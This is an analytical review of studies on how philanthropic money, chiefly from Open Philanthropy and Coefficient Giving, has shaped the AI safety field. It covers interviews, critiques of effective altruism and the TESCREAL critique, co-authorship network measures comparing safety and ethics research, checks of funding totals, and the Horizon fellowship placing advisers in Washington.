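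That makes 217 interviews, but most were about diseases or meat. At most 61 bear on AI safety, and 46 of those come from the history of transhumanism. Starting from transhumanism may have affected the results. Taillandier and colleagues call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, a transhumanist organisation, and they quote a researcher at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford who saw effective altruism as transhumanism continued "in a much wider sense". An interviewer who had started in university machine learning departments might have heard less about transhumanism. Funders included British research councils, the Wellcome Trust and European foundations, and the three declare no financial interest in the subject.

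### Philanthropic metric work

Their central idea is philanthropic metric work, meaning the labour of making, adjusting and defending the tools that compare and rank charities. People decide what to count in these rankings, though the results can look like objective measurements.

In 2015, Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated what one extra dollar of medical research would achieve. Specialists had invented the label "neglected tropical diseases" in the early 2000s to win attention for illnesses such as leprosy and dengue, which donors overlooked in favour of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases, dropped this distinction and put all of them in one group, reasoning that HIV, tuberculosis and malaria were also underfunded compared with other diseases.

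Outside evidence sometimes leads groups to correct their estimates. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, lowered its estimate for deworming pills in 2012 after reviewers found serious errors in the figures behind it. Donors to cultured meat had much less evidence. Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities on effective altruist lines, called its own calculation for one cultured meat group too speculative. It also guessed that affordable cultured meat might take 10 to 70 years, while a promoter had projected about a decade. It still recommended that group and one other because the possible gain was so large.

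### The three-part test, run on AI safety

Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, tractability (how far extra effort could solve the problem) and neglectedness. To get a number, a donor can multiply three quantities:

The good done per extra dollar is the product of three factors: the good done by solving 1% of the problem, the percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources, and the percentage by which one dollar raises the resources.

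To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. Removing the whole risk would then prevent 400 million deaths on average. Suppose also that the world spends $10 million a year on reducing the risk, and that each 1% increase in spending removes 0.01% of it. A donor who adds $1 million raises spending by 10%, which removes 0.1% of the risk and prevents 400,000 deaths on average. If malaria nets save one life for every $5,000, the same donation spent on nets saves 200 people, so giving to AI safety prevents 2,000 times as many deaths on average.

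The 0.01% is the weak point because it is a guess. If the true figure were 2,000 times smaller, the two causes would tie, and nobody has the data to choose between the two figures. Counting future generations makes the problem worse, because the first quantity can then grow so large that AI safety ranks first at almost any tractability above zero. One of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees gave mostly to malaria charities for this reason and called expected values "magic numbers".

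The third quantity shrinks as donors succeed. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to spend $1 billion a year, and at that level an extra $1 million raises resources by 0.1% at most and does about a hundredth as much good. A donor who trusts the test should therefore want to leave a field once it has grown, unless the danger has also grown or the research has become more productive.

In 2016 Karnofsky summarized Open Philanthropy's assessment in words rather than numbers, finding "extremely high importance, high neglectedness and reasonable tractability", with tractability rated lowest. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the size of the possible reward was the main justification for the funding, and that Open Philanthropy relied on intuition where measurements fell short.

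### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

Karnofsky had once refused to recommend a grant to MIRI. Taillandier and colleagues date the refusal to 2011, when he was at GiveWell, though the text they cite for it is dated 2015. He already agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity. But he said he knew too little about AI for his intuitions to matter much, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed the institute. He thought that if its staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into impressive achievements or affiliations.

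This is a sensible rule for an outsider. It lets experts decide, and in 2011 their silence counted against MIRI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, and a subsequent open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute changed how Karnofsky interpreted that silence. Open Philanthropy conducted what it called a "shallow investigation", a set of informal talks with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm about global catastrophes. Such talks are useful for learning the arguments of people who are already alarmed, but they are a poor way to find out how many well-informed people reject those arguments. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, considered the alternatives and found that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from past progress could reliably predict breakthroughs.

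In 2015 Open Philanthropy reversed its decisions on both MIRI and AI safety. Karnofsky explained the following year that no mainstream academic field, or any other, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff. On this view, knowing how to build existing systems did not make AI researchers experts on what much more powerful systems might do, so their lack of enthusiasm for MIRI no longer counted for much.

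Karnofsky may well have been right, since hardly any academics had studied the question. But the new argument removed the check he had relied on before. If no experts exist, a donor has to decide for itself whom to listen to, and the people it picks may become the experts whom later donors consult. Open Philanthropy accepted this risk under its policy of "hits-based giving", in which a funder expects most risky grants to fail and hopes that a few successes will make up for the failures.

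The remaining step was to pay for the missing expertise, and here AI safety differed most from tropical diseases. Effective altruists wanted to create an academic subject in AI, whereas for tropical diseases they mainly bought more of what already worked, such as nets and pills. Alan Fenwick, a founder of a charity that treats one of these diseases, attended the movement's events and was grateful for the money, but few effective altruists tried to develop anything new with him or other scientists.

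This sequence is good evidence of a donor's intentions, because it has dates, a named decision-maker and reasons given in his own words, but it does not show what researchers would have done without the grants. Two of the interviews provide some evidence on that question. A graduate student in computer science had rejected the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. In his account, which mentions no grant, he changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the lives of possible future people matter.

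The other interview was with a computer science professor who stayed away from AI safety because it was a fringe topic. "If I did, I would stop getting funding," the professor said, and would have less money to support students. In this case the ordinary funders narrowed research, whereas critics usually worry that the new donors did. A donor willing to pay for the unpopular topic could have widened what this professor was free to study. This is only one professor, but a study of narrowing that begins when the philanthropic money arrives would miss cases like this.

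### The $211 million figure

Taillandier and colleagues' figure of $211 million for Open Philanthropy's funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, looks wrong. They write that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus between 2016 and 2023, and they also list $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and $14 million for MIRI. The three amounts add up to $255 million, which would leave only about $15 million for all other recipients over eight years. The $211 million is also more than the paper's total for Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants for AI, biosecurity, criminal justice and animal welfare, which is a little over $170 million.

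The $211 million figure comes from the paper itself, and a copying or addition error seems more likely than a gift of that size. The funder's grant records are a better source for the amount.

An error in this figure would affect any argument about where the money went. By the paper's figures, nearly four-fifths of it went to a single university, which makes the donor look mainly like a patron of academic science. If the university actually received much less, either most of the money went to groups that the paper doesn't name or the total is wrong too. The error wouldn't affect the interviews or the account of Karnofsky's reasoning. Nor would it affect the finding that Open Philanthropy wanted to build an academic subject, since a few million dollars is enough to start a university centre.

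### Disagreement inside the movement

Taillandier and colleagues found considerable disagreement within effective altruism, although many critics write as though its donors shared one ideology. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose argument that rich people should give to the distant poor inspired the movement, had reservations about prioritising extinction risk over poverty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described a "disconnect" between leaders who had shifted towards existential risk and the rest of the community. A fellow at Bostrom's institute, who worked on such risks, hoped that the whole thing was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

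The disagreement was also about what philanthropy is for. Some people wanted many self-taught donors to back risky technologies that could overturn whole industries. Others preferred a more managerial approach, with specialists directing money towards steady progress. Taillandier and colleagues interpret the movement's changing priorities as the outcome of struggles between such views. They reject the simpler account that a fixed philosophy led the movement step by step from malaria nets to AI.

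People outside the movement criticized it more bluntly, even in a field it funded. One cultured meat scientist welcomed the money but disliked the "dogmatic thinking", and another interviewee complained that people in a room were making "some little, tiny equation" to justify their spending on a subject they didn't understand.

Anyone making a claim about what "the donors" believed has to specify which donors. But members of a movement can argue for years while a few people approve the grants, and the Open Philanthropy researcher described a tension between leaders and followers. A critic could accept that all these disagreements existed and still argue that the leaders' view prevailed in grantmaking.

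### Public-facing and core effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp's development policy institute, argues that effective altruism had two versions from the start. The public-facing version promoted giving to proven charities for the world's poor, while the core version, which leaders and committed members discussed among themselves, focused most on AI and other existential risks.

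Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's websites without taking part and collected more than 12,000 texts. The paper uses 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums, along with tax forms, grant databases and archived copies of pages that organisations had deleted. Gleiberman did not interview anyone, reasoning that the Centre for Effective Altruism coached members on how to talk to outsiders and that people were franker on their own forums. When the Centre would not confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million, Gleiberman got the title deeds from the land registry.

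In Gleiberman's account, vague and attractive phrases held the two versions together. Earlier propaganda researchers called such phrases "glittering generalities". Everyone approves of them, and each listener supplies the meaning. Four of the paper's many examples are below.

| Phrase | Public-facing meaning | Core meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People count equally wherever they live | People count equally whenever they live |
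| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Expected values calculated from subjective estimates |
| Doing good | Helping poor and vulnerable people | Helping future people by supporting members of the movement |
| The most effective charities | GiveWell's recommended aid charities | AI safety groups, technology think tanks and movement-building |

The Centre for Effective Altruism depicted its recruitment as a funnel, an image borrowed from marketing. A wide audience enters at the top, often through an article or talk about poverty, and a few people come out at the bottom with careers in the movement. The movement's own 2017 survey found that newcomers tended to favour poverty relief and that AI became more appealing with time.

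Gleiberman's best evidence that people planned some of this is a forum exchange from 2011. A high-school student remarked that a new careers organisation, soon renamed 80,000 Hours, always seemed to talk about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly right for the organisation's public face, and that "hardcore members" could hear about existential risk. Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it brought visibility and eventually more people to the real cause. Nick Beckstead, who later worked at the FTX Future Fund, was writing a thesis on the far future while telling reporters about ending global poverty.

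These quotations show that some influential people thought this way, but not how many recruits felt misled, and Gleiberman's own evidence on that is mixed. One member took years to accept longtermism but "never felt duped". Another, who went on to lead a summer programme for gifted teenagers, was happy to find that the leaders cared about the far future, yet thought the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church". By 2019, a guide for local groups warned volunteers against anything that looked like a bait and switch.

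Some of the ambiguity would exist even if nobody had planned it. Two honest people who want to "do the most good" can fund different things, malaria nets if they think the far future is impossible to influence, or AI safety if they think influencing it is possible and overwhelmingly important. Gleiberman accepts that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good, and that even the leaders disagree, but insists that the same small circle keeps winning the arguments about priorities and funding.

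The history of Open Philanthropy makes the theory harder to apply to donors. Gleiberman shows that several founders at Oxford were interested in existential risk well before the movement had a name. Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004. But Karnofsky, who would control far more money than any of them, turned MIRI down in 2011 and changed his mind only in 2015. For at least four years, the core ideas lacked the support of what became the movement's main funder. That funder also never abandoned poverty. Its largest grant, in August 2026, paid for malaria nets, which is a lot to spend on poverty if the cause was merely bait.

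Gleiberman's evidence is stronger on what the movement paid for. Open Philanthropy offered lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on effective altruism or longtermism. It gave more than $5 million to the European Summer Program on Rationality, a programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, after it became independent in 2019. The Atlas Fellowship, run by the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, offered teenagers $50,000 for their education. These examples are good evidence for the descriptive claim because they show donors paying for each stage of people's move towards the movement's core. It is less clear whether the money changed what anyone went on to do, since a teenager who won a mathematics fellowship might have gone into machine learning anyway.

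### The TESCREAL genealogy

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ideas behind the field much further back. Their 2024 article in First Monday introduced many academic readers to TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements or beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four variously look forward to enhanced humans, the settlement of space or superhuman machines. Rationalism here means the online community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

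Both have a history with their subject. Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, lost a job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and now runs the research institute DAIR. Torres was a longtermist philosopher before deciding that longtermism was deeply harmful. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Eugenics was therefore part of the analysis from the beginning.

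In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but that nobody can properly test an undefined one such as artificial general intelligence for safety. That makes it odd that so many people treat building it as an unquestioned goal. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* asks why large technology companies are spending so heavily on it. Gebru and Torres answer that the values behind the goal grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability survive among people who hold those values today.

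The evidence consists of texts, people and organisations that link one movement to the next. Some of the links are solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by genetic selection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit most of the seven labels. Later links are looser. Globaia, in its digest of the article, cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and that many people in AI do not know how close they are to the movements.

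The fullest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. It is a defence from inside the movement, since Brennan is a blogger well known in effective altruism and the essay appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that the movement funded. But Brennan has also criticised effective altruists, and Gleiberman quotes Brennan complaining in 2017 that they wrote about global poverty while giving only to MIRI.

Brennan concedes that the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will kill people, yet both assume that machines can match human minds and that AI will decide much of the future. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the assumptions behind a conversation as a creed that everyone in it accepts. Many effective altruists worry about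 AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise the galaxy.

Torres also objects to the movement's more alarming thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh many certain deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely use repugnant examples, and that Torres offers little evidence of anyone acting on these. Brennan adds that the movement raises money, advises governments and courts influential people, as every social movement does. This last reply is partly fair, but it would also excuse the oil lobby, and normal methods can still give a small group a great deal of influence.

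Brennan argues that philosophy hardly matters to the dispute, because people who expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think about the trillions of people who may be born in the future, and people who don't expect this will worry more about climate change. This is probably true of many researchers. But the graduate student whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed doubted the technical case and was persuaded by population ethics.

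### What ancestry can tell us about a grant

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every link, they have shown only how the ideas descend from one another. People who share an intellectual lineage can have a lot of money or none, so the lineage doesn't establish the effect of a grant, which is the difference between what the recipient did and what the same person would have done without the money.

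Knowing only the intellectual origins of MIRI's ideas would not have been enough to predict either of Karnofsky's decisions about funding it. In 2011 he shared many of the institute's strangest beliefs but recommended no grant. MIRI received funding after 2015, although its ideas had the same origins as before. By then Karnofsky had changed his view of who counted as an expert, and a book and an open letter had been published.

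People also use old ideas for unexpected purposes. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", gave statistics the concept of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in software. To show that an inherited belief still affects a funder's grants, a researcher would need the funder's rejected applications or its staff's notes. If proposals that fitted the belief did better than equally good ones that did not, the belief was affecting the grants. The researcher would still have to find out whether the recipients changed their work.

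Newer writing of this kind tends to treat the genealogy as settled and build on it. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), a conference paper that Grba, an artist and scholar, posted online in February 2026, surveys speculation about AI from science fiction to existential risk research. Grba describes a "techno-utopian complex" of three ideologies rather than seven: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

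Grba says that existential risk research is not monolithic, then concentrates on its dominant stories. Some of the criticism is useful. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity, so a peaceful, fair society that stopped inventing things could count as a catastrophe alongside nuclear war. A donor who adopts that definition accepts a view of the good life as well as a list of dangers. Other parts of the criticism are out of date because Grba relies on books from 2019 to 2022 for claims about what machines cannot do. Whether superintelligence is possible also doesn't determine how much a foundation influences research, since it could waste money on an impossible danger without changing anyone's work or change a whole discipline by funding work on a real one.

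*Whose Safety?* (November 2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro of Data & Society, argues that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people because of the community's roots in eugenics, and that the omission is "not an accident". The paper quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, the other issues cease to matter.

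Tegmark's answer fits the theory, but it also fits a much simpler explanation. Anybody who thinks extinction is likely and soon may put it first because of the number of deaths, without having inherited any idea about race or intelligence. Choosing between the two explanations would require evidence that inherited ideas would explain and fear of extinction would not. Silva's own review of company safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say which dangers would make them hold back a model, hints at where to look. Most of the frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but leave out discrimination, while Nvidia's and Cohere's include it. These companies work in the same industry and draw on the same safety research, so the difference probably comes from who wrote the frameworks, who the companies' customers are and which laws they have to obey.

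## Counts of papers and of money

Researchers and critics have tried to measure, by counting, how separate the AI safety community is from its neighbours and how much money it has received. Interviews and forum posts can show how a community works, but they are a poor guide to these two questions. Some critics and researchers have added up the grants, and two computer scientists counted who writes papers with whom, which bears on Ahmed and colleagues' claim that several circles merged into one community.

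### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover AI or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing", which left 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the papers that were mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

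The second step was necessary because the word lists accepted so many irrelevant papers. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list accepted 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list accepted 56%. The language model did much better, agreeing with two human checkers on more than 90% of a sample of 120 decisions.

But the division into safety and ethics came from the word lists. Each paper's score is the share of its matches that are safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. A score of 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. By this rule, 2,874 papers were safety, 2,959 were ethics and only 609 were mixed. The safety list includes very general words such as "testing" and "validation", so a study of racial bias in hiring software counts as mixed if it mentions testing the software.

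The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It is measured as the share of co-author pairs in which both people are of the same kind.

In a hypothetical group of six researchers, Ann, Ben and Cat work on safety, and each has written a paper with each of the other two. Dan, Eve and Flo work on ethics and have done the same. Cat and Dan have also written one paper together. Six of the seven ties are within a group, so overall homophily is 6/7, or 86%. Each group's own figure is only 75%, because it has three ties inside the group and one outside. The tie between Cat and Dan is included in both groups' figures but is counted only once in the overall figure.

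These percentages mean little without knowing what chance would produce. With three safety researchers and three ethics researchers, 6 of the 15 possible pairs are within a group, so random pairing would give 40%. With nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher, it would give 80%.

Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These values were significantly higher than those in networks where they had shuffled the authors' labels or rewired the ties at random. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

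That conclusion doesn't follow from their definitions. Authors get their labels from their papers, so Cat is a pure safety author only if all her papers are pure safety, and Dan is a pure ethics author only if all his are pure ethics. Their joint paper can't be both, so at least one of them must count as mixed. A pure safety author can therefore never have written with a pure ethics author, and homophily would have been 100% if the calculation had used only pure authors.

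The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 2,328 of them (51%) are mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have put many of these mixed authors on one side, presumably the side their papers leaned towards. So the 83.1% probably means that most collaborations are between people who lean the same way, which is a much weaker finding than that two groups of specialists rarely collaborate.

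The measure is also partly circular. If Ann and Ben have each written only two papers, both together, they will have the same label whatever the papers are about. Shuffling the labels breaks this link, so the real network would score somewhat higher than the shuffled ones even if nobody cared which field a co-author came from. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without that co-author.

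### How few people connect the fields

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers to find the people who link the two fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88%. Roytburg and Miller infer that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them.

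Most of this concentration has little to do with safety or ethics. With shuffled labels, the top 1% were still on 53% of the chains and the top 5% on 86%. A few very prolific authors connect almost everyone in a co-authorship network, including people in the same field. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share of the chains fell to zero in the real network and in the shuffled and rewired ones.

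They also counted how many pairs of researchers a chain of at most five steps could connect.

| Pair | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with shuffled labels | 21.5% |

The third figure is lower than the fourth, which is the evidence for a gap between the fields. But a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. The safety field therefore looks fairly close-knit and the ethics field scattered, which gives some support to Ahmed and colleagues, who described only the safety field.

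The support is limited because the people in this network are mostly not the ones Ahmed and colleagues wrote about. The safety terms include "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and "out-of-distribution" (data unlike what a model trained on), and many engineers work on both without any interest in human extinction. The count also leaves out forum posts and unreviewed preprints, where Ahmed's team found much of the community's research. Roytburg and Miller also did not measure any other pair of neighbouring fields, so homophily between, say, computer vision and language processing might be just as high.

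Roytburg and Miller paid for the project themselves and collected no information about who funded the authors they counted. The gap could come from donors, but it could equally come from separate university departments, conferences and training. Roytburg and Miller point to "separate conferences, funding streams, and academic departments" but don't measure what each contributes. Attributing the gap to donors would require matching the authors to grants. The data start in 2020, five years after Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, so they can't show whether the fields were closer before that funding began.

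The totals are at least relevant to the claim that donors crowded out other questions. Ethics research didn't disappear, and its papers slightly outnumbered safety papers over these six years, despite the large sums going to safety. The count favored ethics because its two specialist conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers. Ethics might also have grown faster without the competition.

### A map of shared problems

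In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what the two fields study rather than who works with whom. They also chose their papers differently. Their ethics collection is all 1,770 papers in the proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier survey and added 1,397 from a list of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. Because that list includes MIRI, Redwood Research and the big AI companies, the safety collection is closer to the community that Ahmed and colleagues described.

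The two researchers listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories from the two lists. They treated it as a sign of overlap when an ethics paper fitted a category written for safety, or the reverse. Relying on one person's judgement is a weakness, though the researchers have published all the labels for others to check.

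They found seven similar kinds of risk in AI ethics and AI safety research, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often do the same work for different reasons. Ethics researchers study explanations so that people can understand and contest a decision after a system has failed them, while safety researchers hope explanations will prevent the failure. Other subjects hardly overlap. Safety papers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help design or judge it, and ethics papers do not examine a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

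Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the abstracts were. They used software to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists year by year. The fields have been growing more similar, mostly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper.

This convergence fits poorly with a simple version of the narrowing claim, since donors were spending more on safety during the same years, which might have been expected to make its research more distinctive. But the convergence may have causes unrelated to funding. After 2022 both fields were studying the same few chatbots, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike.

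Together, the two studies suggest that people in the two fields work on many of the same problems but tend to do so with different colleagues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding was outside their scope and may be a main cause of the hostility between the camps. Their data could help test this because they selected most of the safety papers by institution. A researcher with grant records could separate work by donor-funded institutes from work by company laboratories and see which is further from the ethics field.

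### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

The most widely used funding totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. Fortune (2025) summarised her argument that much of these organisations' money comes from a small circle of effective altruist donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By her count, the donors had given more than $1 billion, and the Trump adviser David Sacks then used her figure.

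Weiss-Blatt opposes the field. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she attacked a film about AI risk for treating two sides as equal when, in her view, the evidence overwhelmingly supports one of them. She objected to seeing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as the author of a Harry Potter fan fiction. Her opposition is a reason to check her sums, which anyone can do because she works from public data.

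Her map of October 2026 puts the total at $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion, or 71%, comes from Coefficient Giving. The total combines grants already made, commitments projected for 2026 and transfers between organisations, and excludes a further $868.4 million.

The projection makes the largest difference. If the map uses Coefficient's forecast of about $1 billion for 2026, past grants make up only $1.034 billion of Coefficient's share, and counting only past grants lowers the total to $1.879 billion. By October, some of the 2026 money was no longer a projection, including August's $352 million.

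| What the total includes | Total | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| The map as published | $2.879B | 71% |
| Without $1 billion projected for 2026 | $1.879B | 55% |
| The same, plus August 2026 commitments | $2.231B | 62% |
| The map as published, plus the omitted $868.4 million | $3.747B | at least 54% |

The highest of the four totals is about twice the lowest, although all four use the same records. Coefficient supplies more than half of the money in each, so the finding that one donor dominates is much more reliable than any of the totals.

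Even $1.034 billion looks high for Coefficient's past grants. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient gave $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of everything it gave. Adding the $351 million that Coefficient reports for 2025 makes $687 million. If the $336 million actually excludes 2024, adding the $168 million for that year brings the total to $855 million. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in which grants are counted as AI safety, since a grant to a university effective altruism group or a biosecurity institute could be included or left out.

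Commitments can also overstate annual spending. Coefficient Giving's recent commitments include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch's grant averages about $23 million a year, so adding the full $68 million to a 2026 total and comparing it with 2025 would exaggerate how fast the field's budget is growing.

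Transfers between funders can also cause money to be counted twice. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which passes $8 million of it to a laboratory. A list of both grants totals $18 million, but only $10 million has entered the field. Such transfers are common because many AI safety funds regrant money from the large donors. One of the newest, Lightcone Commons, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is itself a grantmaker. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that its own table counts some money twice, but says this probably doesn't change the overall picture much. That is plausible, because the regranting funds in its table are small. The effect on Weiss-Blatt's map depends on how many transfers she included. She could avoid the problem by counting money only when it leaves the original donor.

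The choice of which organisations to count can matter more than any of this. In an earlier post, reproduced in a collection of saved links called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt corrected two summaries of the field's funding, totalling $500 million and $883 million. Both left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. She put the true totals closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so including one institute more than doubled the smaller total. Buterin gave the institute the $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and an institute can take many years to spend a gift of that size. Adding it to other funders' annual grants mixes money received with money paid out.

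Coefficient has little reason to dispute the size of the total, since it advertises its own growth. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff complain that they don't have enough people to give the money away. Counting the money can't settle their disagreement with Weiss-Blatt about whether the danger is real, and therefore about whether $1 billion a year is alarming or overdue.

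The total also doesn't show what the money was spent on. Weiss-Blatt describes the recipients as groups that campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Some do, but Coefficient's recent grants also include the $68 million for Epoch's data and benchmarks and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

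## Reporting on funded advisers in Washington

Reporters who cover lobbying in Washington have tried to find out whether grant recipients changed the law, which a list of grants can't show. They ask who works in which office and who funds each position. In the best-known article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon of Politico (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

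The article appeared on 13 October 2023, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation. The three senators he relied on for this work, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for companies building advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Bordelon also found fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees that deal with AI, and at think tanks such as the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

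Bordelon described these people as part of a wider network urging Washington to focus on long-term dangers. Critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from bias, privacy and copyright, where new rules could restrict AI companies sooner. A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of the well-funded AI policy groups recently opened in the capital had links to effective altruism.

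### How the Horizon fellowship works

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon wrote was "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said Horizon's founders started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy and remained consultants until they had their own legal entity and could pay fellows directly. He said that even during that period, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

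Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for students, describes how Horizon selects, trains and places the fellows who start in 2027. Horizon selects them through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid test. From January to March, fellows train part-time online, learning how the government works and how to write memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington meeting technology specialists. In April and May they look for a host, deciding for themselves which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and prepares fellows for interviews, and most get several offers.

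Horizon then pays the fellow, and the host directs the work, so a senator with a small staff budget gets an expert for free. Salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Terms last six months or a year, and fellows may get a second term.

The legal basis depends on where the fellow works. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies while continuing to pay them. Bordelon wrote that it also covers fellows on Capitol Hill, which appears to be a mistake. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) describes the Act as a way for outsiders to pay executive branch officials, and the Act's definition of a federal agency does not include the offices of senators and representatives, which take fellows under House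 and Senate ethics rules. An archived copy of Bordelon's article carries no correction. The mistake barely affects the argument, since outside groups can legally pay for congressional fellows, but other outlets were still repeating it in 2025.

Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. But Open Philanthropy had said in a document last updated in August 2022 that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

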